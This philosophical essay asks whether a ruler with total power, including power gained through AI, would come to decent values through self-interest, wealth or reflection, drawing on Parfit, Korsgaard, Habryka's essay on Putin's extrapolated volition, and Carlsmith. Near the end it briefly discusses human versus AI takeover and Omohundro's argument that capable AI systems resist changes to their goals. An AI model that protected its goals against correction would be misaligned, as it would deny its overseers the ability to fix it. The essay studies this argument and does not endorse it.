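Derek Parfit's further objection to egoism is that an egoist favors himself over other people but doesn't favor the present over the future. He thinks, for example, that he should give up a small pleasure now for a larger one in forty years. Robert Shaver's entry on egoism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why this combination is hard to defend. If the egoist says that only the amount of good matters, and not when it comes, he can be asked why it matters who gets it. If he says that reasons depend on whose they are,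 they might also depend on when he has them, and then someone who doesn't care now about his pension has no reason to pay into it. But a ruler could respond by giving up his concern for the future instead of his partiality to himself. He would then do whatever he currently wanted, and if that was to build shrines to himself, the argument would not have helped his subjects.

Parfit's better-known argument concerns what makes someone the same person over time. Suppose surgeons move half of a man's brain into a new body and destroy the rest of him. The survivor has his memories, character and goals, and the man could reasonably care about this survivor as he cares about himself. Now suppose the surgeons put each half into a different body. The survivors can't both be him, because they are two separate people. Yet he has as much reason to care about each of them as he had to care about the single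 survivor. Parfit concluded that the psychological connections matter, rather than identity in itself. These connections weaken over time, and in a 1976 paper Parfit argued that the rational basis for special concern about one's distant future self weakens with them.

Parfit found the idea consoling. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that his life had once seemed like a glass tunnel with darkness at the end, and that the walls disappeared when he changed his view. He became less concerned about the rest of his own life and "more concerned about the lives of others". A contributor to *What makes me the same person throughout my life?* (2017), an online discussion, quotes the passage. In a footnote to Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that reflection might lead people in general to stop caring about personal identity, which would make them much more impartial. The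 idea would be particularly relevant to a ruler who expected to live for a million years, because whoever enjoyed his empire at the end might remember nothing about the man who founded it.

But Parfit's argument weakens a person's concern for himself without making him care about everyone else. Shaver's entry gives one reply that would restore his self-concern. An egoist can say that each year's self remembers the year before, and that this unbroken chain is enough for him to care about every self in it. People's intuitions about this differ, and Shaver doesn't think they settle the matter. Also, if psychological connections are what matter, the ruler should care most about whoever is most strongly connected to him. In a world with mind uploading, that would be his own copies, so Parfit's argument might lead him to want for a million copies what he used to want only for himself.

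In *The Sources of Normativity*, her 1992 lectures, Christine Korsgaard argues that people can step back from any impulse and ask whether to act on it, so they can't act without treating some things as reasons. What they treat as a reason depends on how they think of themselves. For example, someone who identifies with an immortal soul will avoid sin. But every human being needs some such identity, and Korsgaard concludes that anyone who values anything has to value their own humanity, since it is the source of all their reasons.

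Korsgaard concedes that this doesn't yet give anyone a reason to care about others. Consistency can force me to admit that your humanity matters to you as mine does to me, but I can still ask why yours should matter to me. To supply a reason, she borrows from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who argued that no one could have a language that was impossible in principle to share. If a person named a sensation that only he could identify, he could never be wrong about it, so the name would mean nothing. Korsgaard thinks reasons have to be shareable too. She imagines being tormented by a stranger and asking him how he would like it if someone did that to him. He realizes that he would resent it and would think his tormentor obliged to stop, simply because he himself is a person. Since she is a person too, he has to conclude that he is obliged to stop. To escape that conclusion, he would have to think that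 the torment would be terrible in his case just because he is himself. Korsgaard denies that anyone who understands the question can really think that.

This is hard to believe. A con man has to understand exactly what his victims want and why, yet he gives their wishes no weight. Korsgaard is right that it takes some effort to ignore someone calling your name, but the egoist can say this only shows how susceptible people are to one another's pressure. Her account also requires that other people can reach the ruler. She compares a mind to a town square that others can enter at any time by speaking. Nobody could approach this ruler without permission, and he could have his AI systems screen out any voice he found upsetting.

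G. A. Cohen raised this difficulty against Korsgaard with the example of a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honor. His identity gives him obligations, including some to kill. *Deep Reflection* (2016), a defense of Korsgaard, attributes immoral action to inadequate reflection. A ruler with unlimited time would be a good test of this claim, but someone would first have to define adequate reflection without assuming what it would conclude, which Smith could not do.

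David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that even people who care only about themselves do better if they become the sort of people who keep fair agreements, including when they could gain by cheating. Others can often tell who is trustworthy, and they won't cooperate with those who aren't. This is close to the bargain Glaucon described, and it has the same exception. A ruler whose AI workers supply everything he wants gains nothing from his subjects' cooperation, so he has no reason to bargain with them. If several people ruled together, they might still need one another. Gauthier's argument would then give them a reason to divide the world fairly among themselves, but not to include anyone else.

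Ordinary economic self-interest has the same limitation. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether people who wanted only what was best for themselves could still produce a near-best future, much as Adam Smith's butcher and baker feed the town to earn a living. But the baker feeds people because they pay him, and the ruler doesn't need anybody's money. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that self-interested people might even create digital servants with bad lives if it benefited them.

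Shaver thinks none of the main objections to rational egoism is decisive. In *The Decline of Egoism*, he calls most of the arguments made against it just after Sidgwick poor, but he defends the objection that self-interest often isn't what justifies an action. H. A. Prichard, for instance, did not think his reason to help a drowning child was that helping would benefit him. Most people would agree. A committed egoist could disagree, but that matters less if committed egoists are rare. Shaver also sees little reason to believe psychological egoism, the theory that people aim only at their own good. If that theory is false, a typical ruler would start with at least some concern for others.

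### The abundance argument

A ruler who cares only a little about other people may still spend money on helping them if he is rich enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse set out this argument but are not convinced by it. Selfish wants are usually quick to satisfy, and a tenth house adds much less to its owner's life than the first. Concern for others can take much longer to satisfy, because curing the millionth patient does as much good as curing the first. So once someone is rich enough, spending the next dollar on other people achieves more of what they value than spending it on themselves. The ruler can reach this point by acting on the values he already has, without changing them or reflecting on them.

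A simple formula shows how strong the effect can be. Let the ruler's satisfaction be

U = a·ln(c) + b·g

where c is what he spends on himself, g is what he spends on others, and a and b are the weights he gives to each. The logarithm means that every doubling of his own spending adds the same amount of satisfaction. One more unit for himself therefore adds about a/c, which shrinks as c grows, while one more unit for others always adds b. He spends on himself until the two are equal, at c = a/b, and gives away everything beyond that.

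Suppose a is 1 and b is one millionth. When this ruler has spent only one unit on himself, he values the next unit for himself about a million times as much as a unit for anyone else. His limit, a/b, is a million units, so if he has only a million, he keeps it all. With 2 million he gives away half, and with 10 million he gives away 90 percent. With a trillion he keeps only a million, and 99.9999 percent goes to others. If he were ten times as selfish, others would still get 99.999 percent.

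The argument's weakness is its assumption that every selfish want runs out. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. He might also want to collect as many galaxies as he can. Suppose we add a term d·s to the formula, where s is what the ruler spends on galaxies and d is how much he values each unit of that spending. If d is two millionths and b is still one millionth, he spends half a million units on his comforts and the rest of the trillion on galaxies. Others get nothing, and would still get nothing if he had a thousand times as much. If d were just below b, the galaxy spending would go to them instead. An enormously rich ruler spends nearly his whole budget on whichever want is slowest to run out, even if he prefers it by only a tiny margin.

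Some of these wants depend on having rivals. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention people who want more galaxy-sized art installations than their competitors have. A sole ruler would have nobody to outdo, but several rulers could compete for the entire universe and never be satisfied.

The formula may also be wrong about altruism. Most people care more about saving a stranger from starvation than about making a comfortable stranger more comfortable, so their concern for others also has diminishing returns. If the ruler's concern is logarithmic, b·ln(g) replaces b·g, and he spends b/d units on others however rich he is. With b at one hundredth and d at one billionth, he spends 10 million units on them, whether he has a trillion or a quadrillion. That is a negligible share of his wealth, but it could be a great deal for the people who receive it.

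### What billionaires give away

MacAskill and Moorhouse check the abundance argument against the richest people alive today. They estimate that the world's billionaires hold about $16 trillion in total, which at a real return of 5 percent would bring in $800 billion a year without reducing their wealth. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Among people in general, wealth correlates very little with the share of spending that goes to charity, and within rich countries richer people may even give a smaller share. MacAskill and Moorhouse take this as weak evidence that far greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous.

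The $50 billion is a rough estimate. People with more than $30 million gave about $190 billion in 2022, and billionaires hold around a quarter of that group's wealth. If billionaires give at the same rate as the rest of the group, their share would be $40 billion to $50 billion. The 6 percent is also a share of their income, most of which they reinvest. MacAskill and Moorhouse think their giving could be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend.

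Some donors may also be waiting to give. Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, by MacAskill and Tom Davidson, discusses the possibility that a philanthropist who invested with advanced AI in mind could multiply the money by 10 to 100 before giving it away. We therefore can't tell from a low rate of giving this year whether a donor will give generously later or never give the money away.

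Billionaires are also poor compared with someone who owns the world. A man who wants to build a space company can easily spend $100 billion on it, so he may not yet be rich enough for his own projects to stop mattering more to him than other people do. But his wants grew with his means, and advanced technology would give a ruler many more ways to spend money on himself.

### How small a share would be enough?

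A total utilitarian would think a ruler who gave away 6 percent and spent the rest on shrines had fallen far short of a near-best outcome, but a decent outcome requires much less than 6 percent. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, so one billionth of it would leave everyone else about a hundred stars. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so that share could make everyone now alive extremely rich.

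The original humans could still do badly if the ruler made his gifts conditional on worship. But the largest risk is how he uses everything else. If he creates digital minds to serve him in all his palaces, they could outnumber everyone else by billions to one. If their lives were miserable, the world as a whole would hardly be decent, however well the original humans lived.

Even very weak concern might protect these servants. Suppose that making one happy takes a hundredth of a unit and does as much good as a whole unit spent on a stranger. The ruler who valued galaxies at two millionths per unit and gave strangers nothing would make the servant happy, because he values the servant's happiness at one millionth and the galaxies he gives up at only a fiftieth of that. He would refuse only if it took more than half a unit. A ruler with no concern for the servants would spend nothing on their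 happiness, and one who enjoyed their misery might spend resources to increase it.

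## Would a cruel or fanatical ruler's values come out decent after reflection?

A merely selfish ruler might leave his subjects the resources of a few stars and otherwise ignore them. A ruler who wants people to suffer, or whose ideology requires it, could do more harm the more resources he had. Oliver Habryka's *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (2026) argues that most dictators would probably lose these desires if they reflected. Habryka runs LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, and he posted the essay there in April and debated it at length with commenters.

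### What Habryka claims

The title uses CEV in the loose sense, for one person's extrapolated volition. Habryka imagines that Putin has everything he wants, no longer has to defend his position, can make himself smarter and wiser, and can learn any fact. He thinks Putin is probably a pretty bad man, but guesses that under these conditions Putin, like the vast majority of people, would want a world full of flourishing beings who are happy in recognizably human ways. These beings might be copies of him, his descendants or strange new minds. In the comments, Habryka said he was more than 90 percent confident about Putin's case specifically.

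He doesn't rely on moral realism. He expects most animals and most AI systems would end up with values very far from ours if someone made them wiser, and he allows that humans might diverge radically from one another too. He would much rather extrapolate his own values than Putin's, but he claims that a future shaped by a bad ruler would be far better than an empty universe or one shaped by inhuman values. He was answering people who would rather rush to build advanced AI in America than slow down and risk China aligning it to Xi Jinping's values.

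Habryka suspects that people exaggerate how evil their enemies are. Nations tend to regard foreign leaders as wicked and their own as just, and people assume that someone who is evil in one way is evil in every way. This is a good reason to discount what people say about a foreign ruler, but it isn't evidence of what the ruler wants. We know that Putin invaded Ukraine, but not what he would do if he had nothing to fear. A comment on *imitation learning is probably existentially safe*, another online essay, says more generally that we have no data on what anyone would do after suddenly gaining total power over everyone else.

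### Cruelty as a means and as an end

Much of Habryka's optimism comes from *The Dictator's Handbook*, a 2011 book by the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. It argues that a ruler who depends on a small group of supporters has to buy them off, crush his rivals and keep everyone else down, whatever he would personally prefer. Habryka concludes that rulers do a lot of apparent evil just to keep their position, and that a ruler with secure power would no longer have to. Such a ruler might still love being admired, but his admirers needn't suffer, and their suffering would probably make their admiration slightly less satisfying.

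Thane Ruthenis, a commenter, replied that many people enjoy power over others for its own sake, and that terrorizing someone gives a different thrill from being admired. Many people also enjoy having some group that it is acceptable to treat cruelly, and a world designed to please them would make that group suffer on purpose. Another commenter worried that rulers who have had to be ruthless for decades come to value ruthlessness itself and would defend it after they no longer needed it. Habryka answered that sensible reflection works against this, because people get bored and try not to let accidents of their past determine their values. But a ruler proud of his ruthlessness might see it as a lesson from his career about how people ought to be treated, rather than as an accident.

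One commenter suggested that a sadist really wants the feeling of power, so technology could give him that feeling without any victims. He would probably stop tormenting people if it began to make him feel awful, whereas parents look after their children even when it makes them miserable. In Gibbard's terms, cruelty would be a taste and caring for one's children an ideal. Habryka himself distrusts this argument, since it is tempting to redescribe every preference as a wish for pleasure. Calling cruelty a taste also doesn't give a ruler a reason to stop, just as people who like spinach don't stop eating it because they could have disliked it. A ruler who enjoys real fear has no reason to accept an imitation unless he cares about the victims or doesn't mind being fooled.

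### Hatred that protects itself

The strongest argument Habryka had heard against his view was that some rulers would torture their enemies forever. He replied that a ruler could keep thousands of enemies on the old Earth, torture them there, and still have the rest of the universe to fill with good things. In Habryka's view, the torture would outweigh that good only if the ruler created new people to torture. The ruler would make trillions of copies of an enemy only if he held some unusual theories, for instance that what happens to the copies matters to the original.

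Kaj Sotala objected that obsessive hatred doesn't involve theories of personal identity. Every thought of Bob infuriates the hater and makes him want to hurt Bob more. Once Bob is in as much pain as he can be, only making another Bob feels like progress, and no number of Bobs is ever enough. Habryka thought this sounded like a dysfunctional loop that few people would endorse on reflection. Sotala replied that some people would be glad to be rid of their hatred, but others approve of it. Those people would correctly realize that Bob would be in less pain if they stopped hating him, so they would take care to reflect in a way that could never make them stop.

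Yudkowsky's Fred wished to be free of his hatred, but a ruler who approves of his hatred makes no error of fact or logic by protecting it. Better information could still help if he hates his enemies because of false beliefs about what they did, but not if he knows what they did and thinks no punishment is enough.

A taste for torture in general would be harder to contain than a hatred of Bob. One commenter pointed out that people who enjoy cruelty might find as much beauty and depth in it as others find in art, and might want to explore new varieties of it forever. We would likewise expect an art lover with a universe of resources to want more than the paintings already on Earth. Habryka agreed that such a person would be a much trickier case. He thinks such people are extremely rare, even among powerful officials of authoritarian states, and put the chance that Putin is one at about 3 percent.

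The commenters had little systematic evidence about how rare sadistic rulers are. Habryka said that when he traced reports of sadistic leaders to their origins, he nearly always found propaganda, and that the research on psychopathy had disappointed him whenever he looked into it. His critics cited torturers who wrote about their enjoyment, and prosecutions of people who extort children online into hurting themselves and then tell each other how much they liked it. Those cases show that sadists exist, which Habryka accepts, but not how often sadists come to rule countries. Habryka also argued that psychopathy, like most things in biology, is probably a matter of degree. Steven Byrnes replied that people's feelings about each other range from compassion through indifference to pleasure in the other's pain, which would put some people at the cruel end.

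### Would minds built for a purpose suffer?

A ruler could also cause enormous suffering without wanting it, as people do when they farm animals for meat. Habryka doubts that this would continue with advanced technology, because he thinks the ideal cow for producing meat would have no mind. It would be a pile of muscle and fat cells, or more likely something resembling a factory. He thinks that suffering probably evolved because it was useful to animals, and that a mind designed from scratch for some other purpose would not inherit it. He adds that even if the most efficient design did suffer, a ruler who cared only slightly about its suffering would protect it, and a selfish ruler might protect digital servants for the same reason.

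He applies the same reasoning to courtiers and enemies. A ruler who wants admirers, or armies to humiliate, cares how they behave toward him, and the best imitation of a defeated enemy might have no feelings.

One commenter noticed that Habryka uses this argument only for bad things. If a ruler who wants submission would be satisfied by mindless imitations of submissive people, a ruler who wants to be surrounded by happy people might be satisfied by mindless imitations of happy ones. There would then be neither the suffering that Habryka's critics fear nor the flourishing that he expects. To get the flourishing without the suffering, the ruler has to care what his friends really feel but not what his victims do. That is possible, since most people want their friends to be happy and not just to smile, but someone who wants revenge usually wants his enemy to really suffer too.

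The cow example also assumes that the ruler cares only about the product. Another commenter imagined a ruler who loves unspoiled nature and doesn't mind that wild animals suffer. This ruler would reject mindless substitutes because he wants forests with real predators, and he could fill many planets with them. The same commenter feared indifference more than sadism. A ruler who isn't a psychopath could still ignore the suffering of some group if he kept the limited moral concern that most people have now. Habryka replied that a ruler would have no reason to create beings he doesn't care about. But people have created billions of farm animals without caring much about them, because they wanted something the animals provided. So Habryka's reply depends on his prediction that mindless machines will provide it better.

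### A small court in an empty universe

In his argument about Bob, Habryka compares a small amount of torture with an immense amount of good, so the argument works only if the ruler produces that good. He expects the ruler to do so, because rulers have friends and people they love, share most people's sense of beauty and, if they are patriots, want their country to prosper. He finds the idea of rulers who love nobody hard to reconcile with the biographies he has read.

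Ruthenis answered that a very selfish ruler might not bother to create a vast civilization. He might store nearly all the matter and energy he could reach to prolong his own life, and keep a small court of people who live and die at his whim. There would then be about as much terror as happiness. Ruthenis thinks the result could be worse than nothing, and would at best be a tiny fraction of what was possible.

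Habryka pointed out that the vast majority of people want children, and want their children to have children, so their descendants would eventually fill the universe. But a ruler who planned to live forever might see his heirs as competitors for the energy he was storing. And if only affection for friends and family makes the future good, its value for everyone else depends on whether the ruler's descendants are kinder than he is.

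### Whose reflection, and by what procedure?

Several commenters complained that nobody has defined extrapolated volition precisely enough to predict what it would do to anyone. One said that in practice it usually means simulating a person's thinking for a very long time, and that the simulated person could go mad. The result might then depend more on the procedure than on the person's psychology. Habryka replied that a faulty procedure would be bad for everybody and is no reason to worry about Putin in particular.

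A more sympathetic commenter thought that some versions of the procedure might turn Putin into a saint, depending on which kinds of understanding increased, by how much and in what order. On this view, much malice comes from fear, envy or failing to understand other people, and the right kind of help could remove it without forcing anything on him. *animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures*, an online essay, observes that people's present preferences seem quite sensitive to their circumstances and predicts that their extrapolated preferences would be too. If that is correct, a cruel ruler might become a saint under one procedure and a more consistent tyrant under another, and with an obedient AI he would choose the procedure himself.

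### Who ends up in power?

Habryka grants that people who reach the top of an autocracy are probably morally worse than average, but he thinks they are selected mostly for competence. He guesses that Putin would be at about the 90th percentile on a scale of evil, if there were one.

He measures selection in bits, each of which halves the number of candidates. Picking one person from Russia's more than 140 million takes about 27 bits. Narrowing the population to its worst tenth takes a little over three, which leaves nearly 24 for competence and luck. Narrowing it to the most ruthless person in every thousand takes only about ten, which still leaves 17 for everything else. So most of the selection could be for competence, as Habryka says, and the winner could still be far more ruthless than almost anyone his subjects have met.

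This calculation treats competence and ruthlessness as separate qualities. One commenter argued that they are not separate in a struggle for power, where competence mostly means stopping rivals from combining against you. Stalin's paranoia was how he prevented a palace coup, and without it he would not have been the same successful politician. Another commenter described acquaintances who had won scholarships for "leadership potential" and who relished crushing other people's wills.

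In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann argue that malevolent people are unusually likely to seek power and do exceptional damage when they get it. By malevolence they mean a combination of narcissism, psychopathy, Machiavellianism and sadism, which they find in Hitler, Stalin and Mao.

Studies of ordinary leaders suggest a smaller effect. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé combined earlier studies in *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (2019) and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were only slightly more likely than others to become leaders, and slightly less effective once they did. However, most of those leaders were managers, who rarely face anything like a political purge. In *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros compared politicians using expert ratings and found that autocrats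 were rated more narcissistic, psychopathic and Machiavellian than other leaders. That fits Althaus and Baumann's view, but the experts knew the autocrats' reputations, and Habryka expects people to exaggerate in exactly such cases.

Someone who seizes the world may be a more extreme case than someone who inherits a country. Tom Davidson of Forethought argued in *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* (2025) that taking power by force is evidence of bad character. Suppose one person in a hundred is malevolent, and malevolent people are 20 times as likely as others to seize the world if they get the chance. About 17 percent of those who seized it would then be malevolent. If they were 100 times as likely, the share would be about half.

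Davidson acknowledged that the same inference applies to AI, because an AI that seized power would have shown that its training had failed. The inference is weaker for some people than for others. A person might seize power in a panic to stop someone worse, and the few executives or officials who get the chance might be better or worse than the general population. Habryka partly avoids the problem by limiting his advice to futures in which bad people end up in charge through nobody's particular fault. He would consider committing to destroy everything rather than hand it to whoever raced most recklessly, because otherwise people would have a motive to race.

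AI could also weaken one of Habryka's main safeguards. He argues that people with badly broken minds can't succeed in highly competitive positions, so the worst candidates never reach the top. Even a commenter who shared his distrust of atrocity stories offered Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, as an extreme counterexample. In Hadshar's scenario, the executives of an AI company already control the systems that everyone relies on, so they would not need to manage a coalition of generals for 20 years. Someone who could never have kept such a coalition together might then be able to take power.

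### Fanatics

A fanatic can do terrible things without enjoying them. Habryka thinks true fanatics rarely hold power, because holding power requires paying attention to how the world is, and he expects those who do to lose their false beliefs as they learn more. A ruler who wants sinners to burn in hell only because God demands it should stop wanting it if he learns that there is no God.

Ruthenis doubts that the desire to punish always depends on the belief behind it. A zealot may have come to see punishing sinners as part of a just world, and he could keep that view after losing his faith. This doesn't happen only to religious people. Someone who hates an ethnic group may feel that the world is as it should be only if the group exists and is in pain. Another commenter noted that an all-powerful ruler would more or less become a god himself. If he had always believed that a god may send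 people to hell, he wouldn't have to change that belief to think he may do so himself.

Althaus's later work on ideological fanaticism describes people who combine dogmatic certainty with extreme tribalism and a readiness to use violence. He thinks such people would resist the kind of reflection Habryka relies on. Commenters on the Putin essay argued at length about how many of these people there are. According to Habryka, Althaus defines fanatics as people who defend their ideology at any cost and cannot be reformed, but then counts more than 500 million people as fanatics, including 200 to 250 million Christians. Habryka thought these numbers were at least a thousand times too high for people who fit that definition.

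The estimates used support for ideological violence as a proxy for fanaticism. Defenders of the work said that it described the most extreme type of fanatic, while the estimates also included milder cases. One guessed that perhaps a quarter of the 200 to 250 million Christians would fit even the strict definition. Habryka found that incredible, because most people caught up in extreme movements turn out to be quite normal once the movement ends. His argument about the numbers is stronger, since someone can endorse violence in a survey and still be able to change their mind.

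But for a single ruler, the reason people change matters more than the numbers. Habryka says most fundamentalists hold their beliefs because the people around them do, and would give them up if those people began to push back. A ruler with secure power could surround himself with believers, or with AI systems trained to share his creed, for as long as he liked. Habryka's critics also pointed out that even a very small number of fanatics is dangerous if one of them controls a state.

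### Better than nothing?

Habryka only needs to show that a bad ruler's future would probably be better than an empty or inhuman one. Whether a 90 percent chance of a good future is enough depends on how bad the other 10 percent would be. An empty universe can be scored as 0 and a good future as 1. If the other 10 percent were all hellish, the gamble would be worse than an empty universe if hell was more than nine times as bad as the good future was good. If only Habryka's 3 percent chance of real sadism led to hell, and the other 97 percent of futures were good, the threshold would be about 32 times.

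*animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures* quotes the end of a 2023 note in which Yudkowsky used similar figures. He was considering a way of combining everyone's wishes in which a randomly chosen person rules if negotiations fail. Suppose 1 percent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone but themselves, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Then choosing a ruler at random is slightly worse than nothing, and the 1 percent can demand almost the entire future in return for giving up their hell. A reply to Habryka, posted on LessWrong on May 6, 2026, is titled *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad*, which suggests that the worry extends far beyond dictators.

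The commenters disagreed about how bad hell is compared with heaven, which is a moral question, as sharply as they did about Putin. One would prefer no future to a paradise in which one person is tortured for as long as physically possible. Habryka asked whether people with this view would refuse a wonderful life that included 100 milliseconds of torture every 10,000 years. Another commenter replied that endless torture may be worse than a great many separate instants of it, and that a benefit to one person may not make up for another's agony. Ruthenis took a less strict view but still put the expected value of Putin controlling advanced AI below that of human extinction.

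The comparison with inhuman values is just as uncertain. Habryka would choose Putin's extrapolated values over those of a current AI model, such as Claude, with no human to defer to. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, compares the extrapolated values of Claude 3 Opus with those of a median human. evhub called it "a pretty close call" and said he would probably pick Claude. If he is right, a ruler much worse than the median human could be a worse choice than the AI that served him. One commenter on Habryka's essay argued that anyone able to make a superintelligent AI reliably obey a ruler would probably also know how to give it good values of its own, and that giving control to such an AI would then be better than giving it to any human.

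## Would rulers choose a kind of reflection that could overturn their beliefs?

A ruler who wants to reflect has to choose a method. He could ask his advisors for the best arguments against everything he believes, or only for help in reaching the goals he already has. Philosophers have tried for decades to describe a correct method, with little success. If one method were plainly correct, good advisors could recommend it and explain to a ruler who refused why he was making a mistake.

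### The search for a neutral procedure

In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines a view he is sympathetic to, that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. This view would be easy to apply to a robot with the goal of making paperclips written into its code, because engineers could make the robot smarter and better informed, then check that the goal was still there. People have no goal written down in this way, and many of their loyalties, cravings and principles conflict. They need an idealization procedure, a set of rules for reflecting, to turn these into consistent values. Nobody can test the procedure by checking whether it preserved a person's real values, because on this view the real values are whatever the procedure produces.

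Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or errors of logic but turns most of its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would have the same effect on you. He asks whether your ideal self should have read it. You would call the effect brainwashing now, but after reading the book you would think it had opened your eyes. If your ideal self hasn't read it, they are missing information, and if they have, there is still the question of when they should have read it. Don Loeb objected in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) that there are many ways to become fully informed, and that the same person might end up with different desires depending on which one they took. For example, a ruler might find Parfit sentimental after reading the novel, but might find the novel childish if they had read Parfit first.

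Other choices are just as hard to avoid. Reflective equilibrium begins from a person's considered judgments, and a man who has commanded others for thirty years will begin from different ones than he had as a student. Someone has to decide how far reflection may take him from those judgments, whether any of them are exempt from revision, and whether his present self can reject what his later self proposes or the later self takes over. Carlsmith considers having ten copies of himself think about every step for a thousand years before he takes it, then asks why it shouldn't be a hundred copies or a billion years, and who would check the copies' work.

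Many philosophers hoped to avoid these choices by requiring the person to know everything relevant. Richard Brandt proposed in 1979 that a desire is rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to all the available facts. J. David Velleman replied in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988) that people can represent the same facts in different ways, and that how they do so affects what they want. A ruler could learn about a famine from a table of deaths by district, from photographs or from one mother's diary. All three might be accurate, and perhaps only the diary would move him to send food. He can't take in the facts in every form at once, and no form is the correct one, so knowing all the facts doesn't settle what he would want.

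Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that to know fully what a life is like, you would have to see it as the person living it does, with that person's character and limitations. Nobody can combine all these points of view. For example, someone who has sampled a thousand lives can't also know what it is like to have known only one. Rosati also doubted that the wishes of a being who did combine them would have any authority over you, since that being might have very little in common with you. With advanced technology, a ruler could perhaps live through a subject's life with his own memories blocked. But somebody would then have to compare that life with the ruler's own, using either a ruler's character or whatever character the experience had given him.

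In *Why idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why anyone who thinks that value depends on people's attitudes should care about ideal conditions. A watch needs a charged battery because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a watch with a weak battery may get it wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, every reading would be right and a fresh battery would be no improvement. Likewise, if people's attitudes determine what is valuable, those attitudes can't be wrong about it, and it is unclear why the attitudes people would have after more thought should count for more. Sobel answered that uninformed people may be reacting to a false picture of an option rather than to the option itself. Enoch was not satisfied and repeated the challenge in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

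Sobel's answer works for a ruler who is mistaken about what his policies do. It helps less if the ruler knows the facts and his advisors want him to be more impartial or more imaginative, because he can ask why those attitudes would be better than his own. A moral realist can answer that they are more likely to be correct. But a ruler who accepts realism still has to pick a method for finding the truth, and he will find it hard to trust one that contradicts the beliefs he is most sure of.

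### Ratification without bad faith

Ratification means arranging reflection so that rulers end up endorsing the commitments they started with. Even an honest ruler could arrive at this through steps that each seem sensible.

Suppose a ruler believes that his nation's way of life must last forever and sincerely wants to know whether he is right. He has his advisors simulate a thousand ways of reflecting and report where each one leads. In 300 of them he keeps his belief. In the other 700 he comes to see the nation as one pleasant tradition among many, or loses interest in nations altogether. These 700 results seem absurd to him, so he checks the procedures behind them for errors and finds something to question in each. One simulated self spent too long alone, and another read the skeptics before the poets. The 300 procedures have similar features, but he checks them less closely because their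 results seem right. Then he picks the most rigorous of the 300, goes through it himself, and comes out surer than before.

Carlsmith would defend part of this behavior. He thinks that if a method of reflection would make you give up something you cherish, you may count that against the method. If you couldn't, your current opinions about how to reflect would be beyond criticism. He imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. The patterns compute something that the giant can't explain to the present Carlsmith, a bit like happiness but probably not conscious. Carlsmith could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he can't tell whether the giant has discovered something precious or gone badly wrong.

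A friend of Carlsmith's was distressed that his ideal self might be a villain. Carlsmith thinks the friend need not obey such a self, because what he would become under certain conditions is just another fact for him to respond to. But this also leaves a villain free to refuse to become a better man.

Each method of reflection produces its own ideal self, so the ruler can't choose between methods by asking which one his ideal self would choose. Carlsmith points out that someone who could brainwash you into caring only about paperclips could probably also make you grateful for it afterwards. The ruler's satisfaction with his reflection is therefore very weak evidence that it went well.

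Some results would still be better than others. Carlsmith thinks hardly any of his plausible ideal selves would want to torture cats or devote everything to eating bricks, however much they disagreed about other things. A ruler could therefore adopt only the changes that nearly all of the thousand simulations recommend. If the simulations agreed in rejecting cruelty, that might be enough for a decent outcome, though probably not for a near-best one.

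### What a ruler stands to lose

A simple calculation shows why a ruler might decline open reflection. Suppose he rates possible futures by his present values. Constrained reflection, which leaves his basic commitments alone, leads to a future that he rates at 100. Open reflection has a 20 percent chance of exposing an error that he would now admit if he saw it, and he rates the resulting future at 150. It has an 80 percent chance of leading him to values that he now dislikes, and he rates the future they would produce at 40. The expected rating of open reflection is

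0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 40 = 62

so he chooses constrained reflection.

Now suppose he trusts his later self. He thinks that if long and careful thought led him to values that repel him today, he would probably have learned something, so he rates that future at 130. The expected rating becomes

0.2 × 150 + 0.8 × 130 = 134

and he chooses open reflection. The odds are the same, and so are the two futures. He only has to rate the second future above 87.5 for open reflection to win. If he can't decide between 40 and 130, he needs to be about 53 percent confident in the higher figure.

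Good advisors could offer the distrustful ruler a better option than either choice by simulating the open reflection, showing him the result, and letting him keep only the changes he approves of. He would get 150 if the reflection exposed an error and keep his original 100 if it didn't, for an expected rating of 110. This would correct some mistakes, but he would veto every change that his present self couldn't be persuaded to accept. The trusting ruler would turn the offer down, because 110 is less than 134.

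Whether a ruler rates the second future at 40 or 130 depends largely on whether he pursues the good *de dicto*, meaning that he wants to do whatever is best. A ruler who simply loves his nation's glory will see the end of that love as a loss, while one who serves the nation because he thinks that is best can see the change as a discovery. To rate the second future at 130, he must also believe that reflection would make him a better judge of what is best. A devout man who wants only to do right may humbly regard his future doubts as temptations and rate the second future at 40.

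The distrustful ruler's reasoning is a case of a more general argument in AI research that agents protect their goals. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most sufficiently capable AI systems would resist changes to their goals. Such a system would judge a change by its current goals, and a later version with different goals would do less to achieve the current ones. In a familiar illustration, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die.

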